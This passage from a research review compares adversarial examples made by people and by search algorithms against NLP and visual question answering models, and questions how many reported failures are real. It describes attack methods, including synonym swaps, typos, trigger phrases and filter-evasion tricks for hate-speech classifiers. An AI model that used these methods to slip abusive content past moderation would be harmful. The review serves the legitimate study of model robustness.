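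The comparison by Ribeiro and colleagues comes closest to showing whether differences in sentence structure depend on who makes the edits or on the rules they follow, because neither the people nor the algorithm had to limit their edits to single words. It suggests that people do rewrite more than the algorithm when they can. But the algorithm returned the paraphrase with the best similarity score, and sentences that barely differ from the original probably score highest. It might make much larger edits if it returned its tenth choice instead of its first.

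## How many of the reported failures are real?

A reported failure is real only if the model's answer is wrong for the text it received. An automated edit can lead to a false report of failure in several ways.

An attack may change the true label of a text. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a review praising a film's makers for "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride", which TextFooler changed to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The attack counted as a success because BERT's prediction went from positive to negative, but negative is the better label for the altered review.

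The edit may also leave a text nearly meaningless, so that its correct label is uncertain. In another review, a film hampered by its "paper thin supporting characters" became one restrained by its "paper lean favours qualities".

An attack may also make the text ambiguous. One attack on a model that detects duplicate questions changed "influenced" to "infected", so the question became which strangers had "infected your life the most". Readers who take "infected" as a slip for "affected" will still match this with a question about the greatest influence on your life, but those who take it literally won't.

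### Stricter rules for TextFooler

Morris and colleagues asked people whether two attacks, TextFooler and Genetic, preserved the meaning of a text, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). They proposed a minimum average of 4, but TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28 and Genetic's 2.70. Alzantot and colleagues, who designed Genetic, had reported that people found its examples similar to the originals. The wording of the question may explain the difference, because two sentences that share most of their words can seem similar even if they mean different things.

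The researchers then built a stricter version of TextFooler. They raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement to 0.9, and between the original and altered sentences to 0.98. They chose these thresholds by asking people. They also added a grammar checker. All the attacks below were on BERT.

| Texts | Success, original rules | Success, stricter rules | Meaning rating, original rules | Meaning rating, stricter rules |
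|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% | 3.41 | 4.06 |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% | 3.05 | 3.94 |
| Film-review sentences | 86.6% | 10.6% | 3.37 | 4.18 |
| SNLI | 94.5% | 7.2% | – | – |
| MNLI | 95.1% | 14.8% | – | – |

The table doesn't establish that about nine in ten of TextFooler's successes were false. A similarity threshold is a crude filter that rejects good swaps along with bad ones. The word threshold caused most of the drop, since removing it alone brought success back to between 53% and 87%. Preserving a sentence's meaning is also a stricter requirement than preserving its label. For example, changing "ride" to "motorbike" ruins the sentence, but the reversal in sentiment comes from "baffling" and "sappy."

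A better search would not have raised the success rate much under the stricter rules. When Morris and colleagues combined those rules with Genetic's search method, the attack succeeded on 12.0% of film-review sentences, compared with 10.6% with TextFooler's search. Genetic's search used about 4,400 queries per text, while TextFooler's used 27. Genetic's search was also slightly ahead under TextFooler's original rules, so TextFooler's higher published success rate came from looser rules rather than a better search.

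BERT seems to have been fairly robust to word swaps that people accept as synonyms, at least against the attacks of 2020. *Elephant in the Room* (2020), a separate evaluation, also found that most attacks fooled their targets but often produced unnatural language and did not properly preserve the label.

### What readers make of the altered texts

Asking readers for the label gives a more direct answer. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, readers gave the original label to 72% of altered texts and 89% of unaltered ones, so the attack does not explain all of the disagreement. If the altered texts were originally as easy to label as the others, the edits changed readers' answers on about a fifth of the texts they would otherwise have given the original label (1 − 72/89 ≈ 19%).

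The average hides large differences between attacks. These are the four that also appeared in the comparison with people, with Genetic in a faster version:

| Text | Readers gave the original label | Readers suspected a computer had altered it |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 88.8% | 21.4% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 61.5% |
| Genetic | 84.2% | 46.5% |
| SememePSO | 63.5% | 68.5% |
| BAE | 55.4% | 50.6% |

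For TextFooler and Genetic, the difference from unaltered texts was not statistically significant. BAE's examples did little better than chance, although readers found them less suspicious than TextFooler's, as one might expect, since BAE picks words by how well they fit the context.

BAE and SememePSO both preserved the label 82% of the time in the word-substitution study by Mozes and colleagues. That study used full reviews, while these texts had at most 50 words, so the figures fit the earlier evidence that edits do more damage to short texts.

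Readers who suspected that a text had been altered identified 45% of its altered words. They suspected fewer of the altered texts in which they saw a grammar mistake (45%) than of those in which they saw none (73%), perhaps because they expect people to make mistakes. Unclear meaning was a much better clue, as readers suspected 87% of the texts they rated least clear and 26% of those they rated clearest.

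The overall suspicion rate of 60% is probably too high for typical attacks, because the researchers included as many heavily edited texts as lightly edited ones where they could, and readers were more suspicious of heavy edits. The label results should be less distorted, because the number of altered words had no measurable effect on whether readers gave the original label.

### AdvGLUE

*Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) introduces AdvGLUE, a benchmark that contains both machine-edited and human-written examples. It covers five tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language tests: sentiment analysis, duplicate questions and three forms of NLI. The examples come from 14 sources. Five are word-level attacks, including TextFooler, SememePSO and the typo attack TextBugger. Five change whole sentences, by paraphrasing them or adding distractions such as a random web address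 or "and true is true". The other four are existing datasets that the researchers class as human-crafted.

Wang and colleagues collected the word-level examples by attacking BERT, RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTa models. They kept an example only if it fooled all three targets and changed no more than 15% of the words. Five crowdworkers, who had passed a test on ordinary examples, then labelled each remaining example. At least four had to agree on a label, and that label had to match the original.

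About 90% of the generated examples failed one of these checks. The paper's abstract attributes this to edits that changed the meaning or misled the annotators, but its appendix gives a different picture. This is what happened to every 100 successful word-level attacks, averaged over the five methods:

| Outcome | Film-review sentences | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Did not fool all three targets | 62 | 41 |
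| Changed too many words | 16 | 39 |
| Fewer than four annotators agreed | 8 | 9 |
| Annotators agreed on a different label | 4 | 5 |
| Kept | 10 | 6 |

The 90% figure is not an estimate of how many failures are false, because most of the rejected examples were rejected before anyone read them. An edit that fools BERT but not RoBERTa may still be a real failure of BERT, and so may an edit that changes 20% of the words.

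People rejected 12 of the 22 film-review sentences they saw and 14 of the 20 MNLI examples. Those shares are high, but there are two reasons to think they overstate the problem.

The four-in-five rule is demanding. In a separate test on ordinary examples, the annotators who had qualified labelled 89% of film-review sentences and 80% of MNLI pairs correctly. If their mistakes were independent, about 9% of unaltered sentences and 25% of unaltered pairs would also fail the rule. These are only rough baselines, because real mistakes cluster on difficult texts.

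Requiring an example to fool all three targets may also favour false failures. If an edit really does turn a positive review into a negative one, three good models will all correctly switch to "negative", and the example will pass the filter. An edit that exploits a quirk of one model is a real failure, but the filter will usually reject it.

Annotators rejected some kinds of edit far more often than others. On film-review sentences, they rejected 63% of the TextFooler examples they saw but only 22% of TextBugger's. Readers can usually work out the intended word behind one of TextBugger's typos, but a poor synonym from TextFooler changes what the sentence says.

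Even the finished AdvGLUE benchmark seems to contain mistakes. In one published example, a paraphrasing attack changed "Can I learn MMA at the age of 26?" to "You can learn MMA at 24?". The other question in the pair asks whether one can learn MMA at the age of 24. AdvGLUE still labels the pair "not equivalent", so a model that calls them equivalent is marked wrong for what looks like the right answer.

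### Scores on the three parts

Models did far worse on AdvGLUE than on GLUE. DeBERTa, the best model tested, fell from 92.7 to 60.9, and ELECTRA fell from 93.2 to 41.7. The table below shows accuracy by type of example. The word-level and sentence-level columns are simple averages over the categories Wang and colleagues report. The last four columns are the human-crafted sets.

| Model | Word-level | Sentence-level | CheckList | StressTest | ANLI | AdvSQuAD |
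|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 39.8 | 34.5 | 16.3 | 23.2 | 13.5 | 10.5 |
| RoBERTa | 56.0 | 46.2 | 37.8 | 28.4 | 16.6 | 35.1 |
| T5 | 62.2 | 46.4 | 69.0 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 52.6 |
| ALBERT | 67.5 | 56.5 | 45.6 | 39.7 | 26.9 | 43.9 |
| DeBERTa | 67.2 | 52.3 | 45.1 | 52.1 | 22.8 | 54.4 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models are most vulnerable to human-crafted examples. The scores are consistent with that conclusion, but they are weak evidence about people as adversaries.

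Only ANLI consists of examples that people wrote one at a time while trying to fool a model. CheckList uses expert-written templates, which produce sentences such as "I think this movie is perfect, but I used to think it was annoying." StressTest uses expert rules to generate problems about numbers. AdvSQuAD, which contributes just 57 test examples, uses Jia and Liang's distracting sentences. The sets also cover different tasks, so part of any gap between them may reflect task difficulty.

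Models are also at a disadvantage on ANLI because its test sets contain only examples that earlier models got wrong, which helps explain the scores below chance. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a new model can score well on data filtered this way merely by making different errors from the models used to select the examples. But they argue that AdvGLUE exposes weaknesses that models share, since ELECTRA scored lower than RoBERTa even though no attack had targeted ELECTRA.

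Wang and colleagues also put the word-level examples through the four-in-five vote but accepted the human-crafted sets as they were, reasoning that the sets' design or earlier crowdsourcing guaranteed the labels. If some of those labels are wrong or disputed, models lose points on the human-crafted part that they would not lose on the word-level part.

These scores date from 2021, so they describe the models of that period and not current ones.

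### Does an altered text have to look untouched?

An example can keep its true label and still look strange. Whether that matters depends on the attacker's purpose. Someone slipping an insult past a filter may not care if it looks odd, but someone writing a fake review or a phishing email has to convince the reader.

In *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (2025), Tonni, Faustini and Dras asked crowdworkers to rate film-review sentences from 1 (certainly written by a person) to 5 (certainly altered by a computer). The altered sentences came from TextFooler, Genetic, BAE and an attack that makes typos. Readers gave a 4 or a 5 to 27% of the altered sentences and 17% of the originals. The figure was 21% for TextFooler and Genetic, whose average ratings did not differ significantly from those of the originals.

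This is far below the 60% in the larger, earlier survey. Tonni and colleagues suggest that the results agree better if every rating above 1 counts as suspicion, which gives 71% for altered texts. But by that count readers also suspected 61% of the originals, compared with 21% in the earlier survey. A more likely explanation is that the earlier survey included many heavy edits and told readers that the program replaced words.

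Instructions clearly have some effect on ratings. When Tonni and colleagues told a new group that most of the sentences had been altered, the average rating rose from 2.42 to 2.64 for altered sentences and from 2.05 to 2.42 for originals. The warning made readers more suspicious without making them better at telling the two apart. Readers also disagreed with each other, with all three raters giving the same score to only 43 of 315 sentences.

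In a second study, *Some Odd Adversarial Perturbations and the Notion of Adversarial Closeness*, Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025) showed readers original and altered texts with the changed words in colour and asked how close the two were. Readers rated only 17% of the film-review sentences that TextFooler had altered, and 10% of the Trustpilot customer reviews it had altered, as "very close" to the originals. For example, TextFooler had changed "china", the country, to "porcelain", and a customer's "bill" to "lois", the French for "laws".

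The researchers then barred the attack from changing names, breaking inflections or using foreign words, and reran it on the 449 worst-rated Trustpilot texts. Ratings improved for 247 of them. Some would probably have improved on a second rating anyway, because one harsh judgement can put a text among the worst.

How close an edited text is to the original is also a poor guide to whether a failure is real. The Trustpilot classifier predicted the reviewer's gender, which editing the review cannot change, so even an absurd edit leaves the true label the same.

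### Wrong labels in human-written data

Failures found by people can also be false. In the word-substitution study, only 58% of the human-edited reviews that fooled the model kept their original sentiment. When people write a text from scratch, it has no original label to preserve, but the label they give it may be wrong. Researchers call this label noise.

Collecting only the examples that fool a model raises the share of wrong labels. Suppose people write 1,000 NLI hypotheses and mislabel 50 of them, and the model is right 90% of the time. The model makes 95 real errors on the 950 correctly labeled examples. It also gives the right answer on 45 of the 50 mislabeled ones, and each of those looks like an error. Mislabeled examples therefore make up 5% of the full set but 32% of the apparent failures (45 of 140). If the model is right 98% of the time, there are 19 real errors and 49 false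 ones, so 72% of the apparent failures are mislabeled examples.

Checking removes many wrong labels, but it catches careless mistakes better than ambiguous cases. Suppose an example needs the support of two out of three checkers, roughly as in ANLI. If the writer clicked the wrong button and each checker has a 10% chance of making the same mistake, about 3% of the bad labels get through. If the text is so ambiguous that each checker is as likely to agree with the writer as not, half get through. A verified dataset may therefore contain few careless labels but disproportionately many disputed ones.

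One ANLI example shows how a label could be disputed. The premise describes a Slovakian fashion model who appeared twice on the cover of *Vogue Italia*, and the hypothesis is that she lives in Italy. The official label is neutral, since the premise doesn't say where she lives. The target model chose contradiction, and a reader who assumes that a Slovakian lives in Slovakia might do the same. The stricter reading is better, but the example tests knowledge of a convention about what counts as an inference as well as understanding of the text.

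Some examples may be hard for models because people disagree about the answer too. The available evidence doesn't show how common this is. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. The machine-edited part of AdvGLUE reached nearly 0.6 after filtering, which they describe as comparable with ANLI and with SNLI, whose examples weren't written to fool a model. That is mildly reassuring about ANLI, but the average could still include a group of disputed examples. Finding them would require new readers to label the examples without seeing the writer's answer.

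### Measuring the gap between people and models

A dataset of real failures should be easier for people than for models. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, turn this into a score, AdvScore, based on the answers of both groups. They use item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates people's skill and the difficulty of questions together. The probability that someone with skill β answers a question correctly is

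p = σ(γ(β − θ))

where θ is the question's difficulty, γ is how sharply it separates strong from weak answerers, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. When skill equals difficulty, p is 0.5.

For each question, the margin μ is the probability that a typical skilled person is right minus the same probability for a typical skilled model. The full score is

AdvScore = μ × (1 + κ) / (1 + δ)

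The bonus κ rises with γ. The term δ measures how much the predicted success of the most skilled people varies. Sung and colleagues include it to penalise ambiguous questions, such as "What is a capital of Georgia?", where the answer could be Atlanta or Tbilisi.

The formula lowers the score of such a question mainly through γ. If skill doesn't help, γ is close to zero, everyone's predicted probability is close to 0.5, and the margin almost disappears. The experts' predictions then hardly vary, so δ and the penalty based on it are also close to zero. The penalty is largest for questions that separate strong experts from slightly weaker ones, and those questions may be clear. Even then, it removes at most a third of the score, because δ can't exceed 0.5.

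A wrong official answer also lowers the margin, since skilled people will be marked wrong along with the models. The score is therefore useful against label noise, but it requires collecting many human answers.

Sung and colleagues scored four datasets, using ten language models released over several years:

| Dataset | Margin (μ) | AdvScore |
|---|---|---|
| AdvQA, their own question set | 0.17 | 0.31 |
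| Quizbowl questions from *Trick Me If You Can* | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| FM2, claims for fact-checking | −0.05 | −0.07 |
| Bamboogle, two-step general knowledge questions | −0.12 | −0.21 |

The negative scores mean that skilled models did better than skilled people. FM2 and Bamboogle have had negative scores since 2022, and people have lost much of their lead over models on the Quizbowl questions, which had the highest score in 2020. A real failure can thus disappear within a few years of being collected. AdvQA ranks first partly because its writers were rewarded for high scores on the same measure. Only FM2 is a classification task, and none of the four datasets contains machine-edited text, so AdvScore has not yet been used to compare human and automated adversaries.

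## Which failures of text classifiers does each side miss?

People mostly find examples that make a model fail at reasoning, such as comparing dates, working out whom a sentence is about or supplying a fact that the text leaves out. Search algorithms mostly find changes in wording, such as a rarer synonym or a changed letter, that flip the prediction even though a reader would draw the same conclusion. Each method rules out much of what the other finds. But researchers also set people and algorithms different tasks, so a kind of failure can be missing from a dataset because nobody was looking for it.

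### Reasoning that the text leaves to the reader

*ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* gives the most detailed count of the failures people find. A linguist spent several hundred hours labelling the 3,200 examples in ANLI's development sets, all of them verified model errors. Each of the 40 labels named a kind of reasoning, and the linguist applied one only when that reasoning helped to settle the correct answer. An example could receive several labels, so the labels' shares add up to more than 100%.

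| Kind of reasoning | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside facts and plausibility | 58.4% | 62.7% | 63.9% |
| Numbers, including dates and ages | 40.8% | 38.5% | 20.3% |
| Word meaning, negation and simple logic | 31.4% | 41.2% | 50.2% |
| Word order, hints and wordplay | 29.5% | 29.1% | 25.6% |
| Names and references | 24.5% | 29.4% | 27.5% |

According to one first-round premise, the English cricketer John Barnard was born in July 1794 and died in November 1878. The worker wrote "John Barnard died before his fifth birthday." The dates contradict this, but BERT labeled the pair neutral.

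The labels are partly subjective. When a second linguist labelled 200 of the examples, the two agreed fairly well about numbers (kappa 0.68) but poorly about outside facts and plausibility (kappa 0.16). Numbers clearly played a part in about 40% of the early examples, but the finding that most examples need outside knowledge rests largely on one person's judgement.

Trivia experts used some of the same kinds of reasoning. Wallace and colleagues classified 100 of the experts' Quizbowl questions and found that 25% required several steps, 15% combined facts that the training data gave separately, and 5% required logic or calculation. One question asks for the man whose memorial building was the site of the "I Have a Dream" speech. The answer is Abraham Lincoln, but the model predicted Martin Luther King Jr.

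The experts' most common tactic, in 38% of the questions, was to paraphrase a clue so that the model could no longer match it to wording it had seen. Another 26% contained clues that were new to the model, so they may reveal a gap in its knowledge rather than a weakness in reasoning.

### Tactics change with the target

The failures people find also depend on the model they attack. The clearest evidence comes from reading comprehension, where the model answers by selecting a stretch of a passage instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) used the same procedure to have crowdworkers write questions against three models. Workers beat BiDAF, an older recurrent network, on 59.4% of attempts, BERT on 47.1% and RoBERTa on 44.0%.

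The researchers then examined 100 questions from each collection, along with 100 from SQuAD, an ordinary dataset whose writers had no model to beat. For 57% of the SQuAD questions, the passage stated the answer in nearly the same words as the question. This was true of only 8% of the questions that beat BiDAF. People writing against a model paraphrased more, and as the model got stronger, they relied more on outside knowledge and on linking several pieces of information.

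The passage in the study's sample task says that hunters shoot some animals as pests, and that a few former pests, such as wolves, are now legally protected. An easy question would be "Which animals are now protected?" An adversarial question, invented for illustration, might be "What could a farmer's great-grandfather shoot that the farmer can't?"

Comparison questions, such as which of two events came first, made up 11% of the questions that beat BiDAF, but only 1% of those that beat BERT and 3% of those that beat RoBERTa. BiDAF also did much worse than the other two models on a separate dataset in which 60% of the questions are comparisons. The samples are small, but the pattern makes sense if people used comparisons only where they worked. The later collections therefore probably contain few comparison questions because the models were better, not because people overlooked them.

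Examples that depend on numbers became less common in the later rounds of ANLI. Most of the fall came in the third round, mainly because its premises came from a wider range of sources. Numbers mattered in 39.7% of the examples with Wikipedia premises, compared with 17.2% for news, 10.5% for how-to guides and 3.5% for fiction. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* suggests that the small dip in the second round may have occurred because the target model had trained on examples from the first.

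### Hostile words and hostile meanings

Hate speech detection shows another strength of human adversaries, which is that they can separate what a text means from how it sounds. Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, trained 20 people to attack a series of RoBERTa classifiers over four rounds. The annotators produced about 41,000 entries. From the second round on, they also labelled each hateful entry by type:

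| Type of hate | Entries that fooled the model |
|---|---|
| Support for hateful people, groups or events | 55.4% |
| Animosity (implicit or subtle abuse) | 46.4% |
| Derogation (open insults and attacks) | 28.3% |
| Dehumanising language | 24.8% |
| Threats | 18.2% |

The figure for support comes from only 207 entries, while animosity had more than 3,400. The models recognised open threats much more reliably than abuse that a reader has to infer.

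The classifiers also labelled harmless text as hateful. In the first round, the model misclassified 64.6% of the non-hateful entries and 49.2% of the hateful ones. (The paper's prose reverses these figures, but only the order in its table fits the overall rate of 54.7%.) The tricks that the researchers later suggested to annotators included aiming harsh words at an object, as in "this cup is totally rubbish", and using a word such as "black" for the colour of a cat.

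Annotators also edited existing entries just enough to reverse the correct label, for instance by changing the target of an attack from "black people" to "the local council". A classifier that responds only to the angry tone will still label the new version hateful. Vidgen and colleagues do not report how often the model misclassified entries edited this way, and annotators made such edits without seeing the model's output.

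### What looks irrelevant to a person

Search algorithms follow a model's outputs or gradients, so they find failures that few people would think to look for. They have changed predictions by substituting rare synonyms, replacing "mood" with "mooP", adding the trigger "zoning tapping fiennes" and turning "is" into "was". Nothing in the meaning of these edits suggests that they should change a prediction.

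People can use some of these tactics when told to. In the second round of the hate speech project, the researchers assigned annotators tricks including stretching words, putting spaces between letters, replacing letters with symbols and choosing rare insults such as "misanthropes". The tricks came from earlier research on the weaknesses of hate speech models, so the study doesn't show that annotators would have thought of them on their own. It also doesn't give a success rate for each trick.

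People occasionally find a failure of this kind. In the Quizbowl study, a neural model could identify Tiananmen Square from a clue about the "World Economic Herald", a newspaper. One writer added a clue about "the history of shaving", a joking name for a poster that runs from a bearded Marx to a clean-shaven Mao. The model then no longer recognised the newspaper clue. An algorithm could have tried thousands of distracting phrases.

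### Why algorithms miss reasoning failures

A typical search algorithm can't determine the correct label of a new text, so it keeps the original one. This is only safe if the new text means much the same as the old one, and changing a number can alter the meaning. Suppose that a hypothesis correctly gives John Barnard's age at death as 84, and the model labels it as entailment. The algorithm changes 84 to 83, which makes the hypothesis false. A model that can calculate the age by subtraction will correctly switch to contradiction, but the algorithm will record a successful attack. A model that can't will stay with entailment, and the algorithm will record a failed attack even though the model is now wrong.

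Designers can avoid such mistakes by limiting attacks to near-synonyms, but then the attack no longer tests numbers at all.

These attacks have a similar problem with coreference, which means working out what a pronoun or description refers to. In "The coach thanked the captain because he had stayed calm", replacing "he" with "the coach" changes who stayed calm, so the correct label of an NLI pair may change too. The attacks also skip pronouns because they are on the standard lists of stop words.

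Using world knowledge is harder still for the algorithm, because it would need a source of facts. In one ANLI example, the premise is that a film came out on 5 October 1935, and the hypothesis is that it came out in the same month as Halloween. The worker knew that Halloween is in October, but a list of synonyms for "October" would not include that fact.

Not all programs have this limit. An expert can write a rule that generates problems about numbers and computes the answers, as in the StressTest dataset. But the expert has to decide in advance which weakness to test.

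Attacks that rewrite whole sentences could in principle find more of these failures, but the early ones were unreliable. When Wallace and colleagues applied a paraphrasing network from 2018 to Quizbowl questions, only 3% of its paraphrases were valid. Current language models would probably do much better.

### Why people miss failures on easy inputs

People tend to look for inputs that a reader would find hard. Bartolo and colleagues encouraged this by telling workers in the interface that the AI was "quite smart" and that they should ask hard questions. The questions got harder for people as the target model got stronger. At least one of three other people could answer 88% of the questions written against BiDAF, 85% against BERT and 83% against RoBERTa.

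This trend has two possible explanations. Workers may have switched to harder questions when easy ones failed to fool the model, or they may have kept trying easy questions that a stronger model answered correctly. The trend would reflect the workers' habits only in the first case.

ANLI's writers had to explain why they thought the model had failed, and their explanations for the development examples use the word "confused" 218 times and "know" 343 times. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* suggests that the writers may have been treating the model as a mind. "Know" is weak evidence for this, because 263 of the 343 uses come from neutral examples, where the writer was probably explaining that "we don't know" whether the hypothesis is true. "Confused" is better evidence, although people also call a satnav confused without meaning it literally.

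People often cannot predict what will confuse a model from what confuses them. On ordinary Quizbowl questions, the computer system did well in the first half, where people struggle, because an obscure clue such as the title of an aria can be enough to identify an opera. Even experts misjudged which clues the models would recognise. One writer used a clue about Kraków becoming a free city, and the model immediately identified the answer, the Congress of Vienna. Several writers said the interface was most useful for exposing such overused clues. With this help, the writers produced questions that were harder for models but no harder for people, so people can overcome the habit of looking for inputs that they themselves find difficult.

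Small edits also rarely succeed, so most people would give up on them. Ribeiro and colleagues measured a 4% success rate for changing "is" to "was". At that rate, someone who tried the edit in ten suitable sentences would have about a one-in-three chance of seeing even one flip. An algorithm can apply the same rule to thousands of sentences and measure how often it works.

Nor can people try everything. At ten seconds each, testing every one-character change to a 200-character text would take a person about 38 hours.

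Some hate speech annotators did try to be systematic by keeping one sentence frame and changing only the group it named. They wanted both to cover every group and to get as many errors as possible from a weakness they had found. Vidgen and colleagues banned this because a model trained on many copies of one frame can learn to recognise the frame. A program can test one sentence with 29 different groups in seconds, so the annotators' time is better spent on something else.

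### Do experts find more than crowdworkers?

Kovatchev, Chatterjee and colleagues (2022) report in *longhorns at DADC 2022* that their team of experts, including linguists and computer scientists, won a contest to fool a reading comprehension model. The model got 62% of their questions wrong. The team recommends using linguistic knowledge to plan questions systematically.

That is well above the 44% that crowdworkers achieved against RoBERTa in *Beat the AI*, but the two projects were set up differently. The 62% is also the winning team's result, while the 44% is an average over all the workers, the best of whom may have done much better.

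Experts may also choose where to attack. In *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks* (2022), three annotators with postgraduate degrees in linguistics and language processing skipped any passage where they agreed that it would be difficult to write even one question that fooled the model. Suppose that an annotator can fool a model 70% of the time on half the passages and 30% of the time on the rest. Skipping the difficult half would raise the annotator's success rate from 50% to 70% without any change in skill. The three annotators do not claim to have shown that experts have an advantage, because they had too few examples to draw strong conclusions.

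Technical expertise doesn't always help. In the word-substitution study, researchers who worked on language processing did worse than crowdworkers.

Knowledge of the subject may matter more, especially for deciding which failures to look for. *HateCheck* (2020) is a set of 29 tests for hate speech classifiers, and its designers interviewed 21 people working for non-governmental organisations. One test covers reclaimed slurs, which are insults that members of the targeted group now use among themselves without hostility. The interviewees had raised this issue, and the designers asked members of the relevant groups whether the test sentences were realistic. A crowdworker without that experience might not know about such uses, or might label them as hateful.

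### Missed, or never attempted?

To show that an adversary missed a failure, a study must establish that the model had the weakness and that the adversary had a fair chance to find it. Most gaps in these datasets don't meet that standard.

Vidgen and colleagues mention reclaimed slurs as a known problem for classifiers, but they don't include them in the 22 tricks assigned to annotators or count how often they appear. The study therefore can't show whether annotators would have found this weakness without help.

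People also miss failures caused by typing errors. Quizbowl writers had no reason to try typos such as "mooP" because they were writing questions for a tournament, where good grammar is part of the format. Spelling errors appear in about 5% or 6% of the labelled ANLI examples, but the linguist's label doesn't separate deliberate errors from accidental ones.

The word-substitution study by Mozes and colleagues provides much better evidence of failures that people missed, since people and the TextFooler algorithm attacked the same reviews. TextFooler had about 157 valid successes and people had about 48. Even if TextFooler also succeeded on all 48 of those, about 109 reviews had a weakness that people missed. People made far fewer attempts, so this shows only what they overlook in a short session, and they might have found some of these weaknesses with more time.

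There is no equally direct test of the failures that algorithms miss. The closest evidence comes from *HateCheck*, which uses fixed tests instead of a search. The last target model in the hate speech project classified 95% of the *HateCheck* sentences correctly, but 27.7% of the entries that annotators wrote in the final round fooled it, so people were finding weaknesses that the fixed tests did not cover. The 95% may overstate the model's ability, because some of the tricks assigned to annotators resembled the tests, and the model had trained on the resulting entries.

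The argument that search algorithms miss failures involving numbers and coreference is based on how the algorithms work. An attack that assumes the label hasn't changed can't properly test an edit that changes it. Excluding pronouns is a much weaker limit, because a designer could remove pronouns from the list of stop words.

### Which weaknesses remain in newer models?

Recent models still show some failures of both kinds. Word swaps fooled GPT-4o (2024) on most of the short sentences that Guo and colleagues attacked, although the success rate doesn't account for swaps that changed the sentiment. The human-written examples in ANLI's third round were still hard for the Gemma 3 model (2025) that Perez and colleagues tested, but the model's overall score doesn't show whether numbers, references or disputed labels caused the errors.

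The weaknesses that Quizbowl writers exposed have shrunk more clearly, since skilled people now have only a small lead over strong models on those questions. The figures for implicit hate come from RoBERTa models that annotators attacked in late 2020 and early 2021, so they are weak evidence about a classifier built on a current language model.

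## What does each side find in vision-language models?

People who attack visual question answering (VQA) models usually keep the image unchanged and look for a question the model can't answer, such as how many drawings are on a cat's tie. Algorithms usually start from a question the model answers correctly and look for a small change that shouldn't affect the answer but does. They may shift each pixel's brightness very slightly, replace "what" with "which" or move a cube to another corner.

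### Asking the model something it can't answer

Sheng and colleagues built their AdVQA dataset from photographs of everyday scenes in COCO, the image collection used for VQA v2, then the standard VQA dataset. Their target model, MoViE+MCAN, had won the 2020 VQA challenge. The people who wrote the original VQA questions had already been asked for ones that a smart robot probably couldn't answer, but they had no model to test their questions on.

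In AdVQA, a writer looked at a photograph, with a magnifier for small details, and typed a question about it. The model answered, and the writer judged whether the answer was wrong. The task ended when the writer claimed an error or had tried ten questions, though writers could skip an image after three failures. Two other people then checked that the model's answer was wrong and that the question was valid, and a third broke ties. A question was valid if answering it required the image and the image gave a clear answer. "What is the capital of USA?" is invalid because it doesn't require the image, and "What is the person doing?" is invalid if the image shows several people doing different things. Writers earned a bonus only for verified errors. Finally, ten people each answered the question or marked it as unanswerable.

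People writing questions for AdVQA produced 75,669 and claimed that 43.71% had fooled the model. Checkers confirmed 28,522 of these claims, or 37.69% of all the questions, compared with 9.52% in Adversarial NLI. They also confirmed a larger share of the claims (86%, compared with about half in Adversarial NLI), perhaps because people agree more easily that "samsung" is wrong for an LG television than that "neutral" is wrong for a pair of sentences.

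Part of the difference in error rates comes from the task. A VQA model chooses from thousands of answers instead of three, and this one scored only 73.6% on the ordinary questions in VQA v2. Ambiguity accounts for some of the lost points, since people scored only 80.8% when compared with each other. Even so, deliberate attempts to fool the model probably added much less than 38 percentage points to its error rate.

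A verified example took an average of 5.25 attempts and 226 seconds. At that rate, the verified examples alone would have required about 150,000 questions, twice the reported total. The total may leave out some failed attempts, in which case the true verified rate is at most 19%, or the project may have counted attempts in some other way.

### Counting, reading and rare answers

AdVQA questions average 7.8 words, compared with 6.3 in VQA v2. Sheng and colleagues suggest that writers had to be more specific, for instance about which person they meant.

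The kinds of answer changed more than the length. This table compares the two test sets and gives three models' scores on AdVQA. The first model is the target model retrained from a different random starting point. BERT received only the question, and M4C can read text in images. The majority column shows the score for always giving the most common answer of each type.

| Answer type | Share of VQA v2 | Share of AdVQA | Majority answer | New copy of target | BERT, no image | M4C |
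|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 38.4% | 17.9% | 62.3 | 52.7 | 67.6 | 56.7 |
| Number | 12.3% | 41.9% | 31.1 | 33.6 | 26.9 | 38.0 |
| Other | 49.3% | 40.2% | 9.3 | 14.6 | 9.3 | 22.7 |

Writers favoured counting questions. Three models correctly answered "2" to the VQA v2 question "How many cats are in the image?" An AdVQA writer asked how many cartoon drawings were on the cat's tie. There were four, but the models answered 1, 1 and 2. However, number questions make up only 31.8% of the AdVQA validation set, and Sheng and colleagues don't explain why the validation set differs so much from the test set.

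The models were also weak at reading text in images. Text-recognition software found the answer written in the image for 15.4% of the validation questions. M4C, which can process such text, had the best overall score in the main comparison, 33.5%, although several models without this ability scored higher than M4C on VQA v2.

About half of the answers (50.9%) also never appear in VQA v2's training data. A classifier can only give answers from its fixed list, and a standard list covers 77.2% of the validation questions. That list doesn't include "pub", the word on one sign, or "sanssouci", the name on the side of a boat.

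Sheng and colleagues conclude that the answer list doesn't explain the low scores, since a model with perfect reasoning could still reach 77.2%. But the list does make the attack easier, because the model is certain to get a question wrong if the answer isn't listed. If the target model's list was similar and the 77.2% holds for the whole dataset, about 6,500 of the verified errors were on questions with unlisted answers. Leaving those questions out would lower the verified rate from 38% to about 32%.

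### Why one copy scores 10% and another 27%

The copy of the target model that people attacked supposedly got every question in the AdVQA test set wrong, yet it scores 10.3% on that set, and the new copy scores 26.6%.

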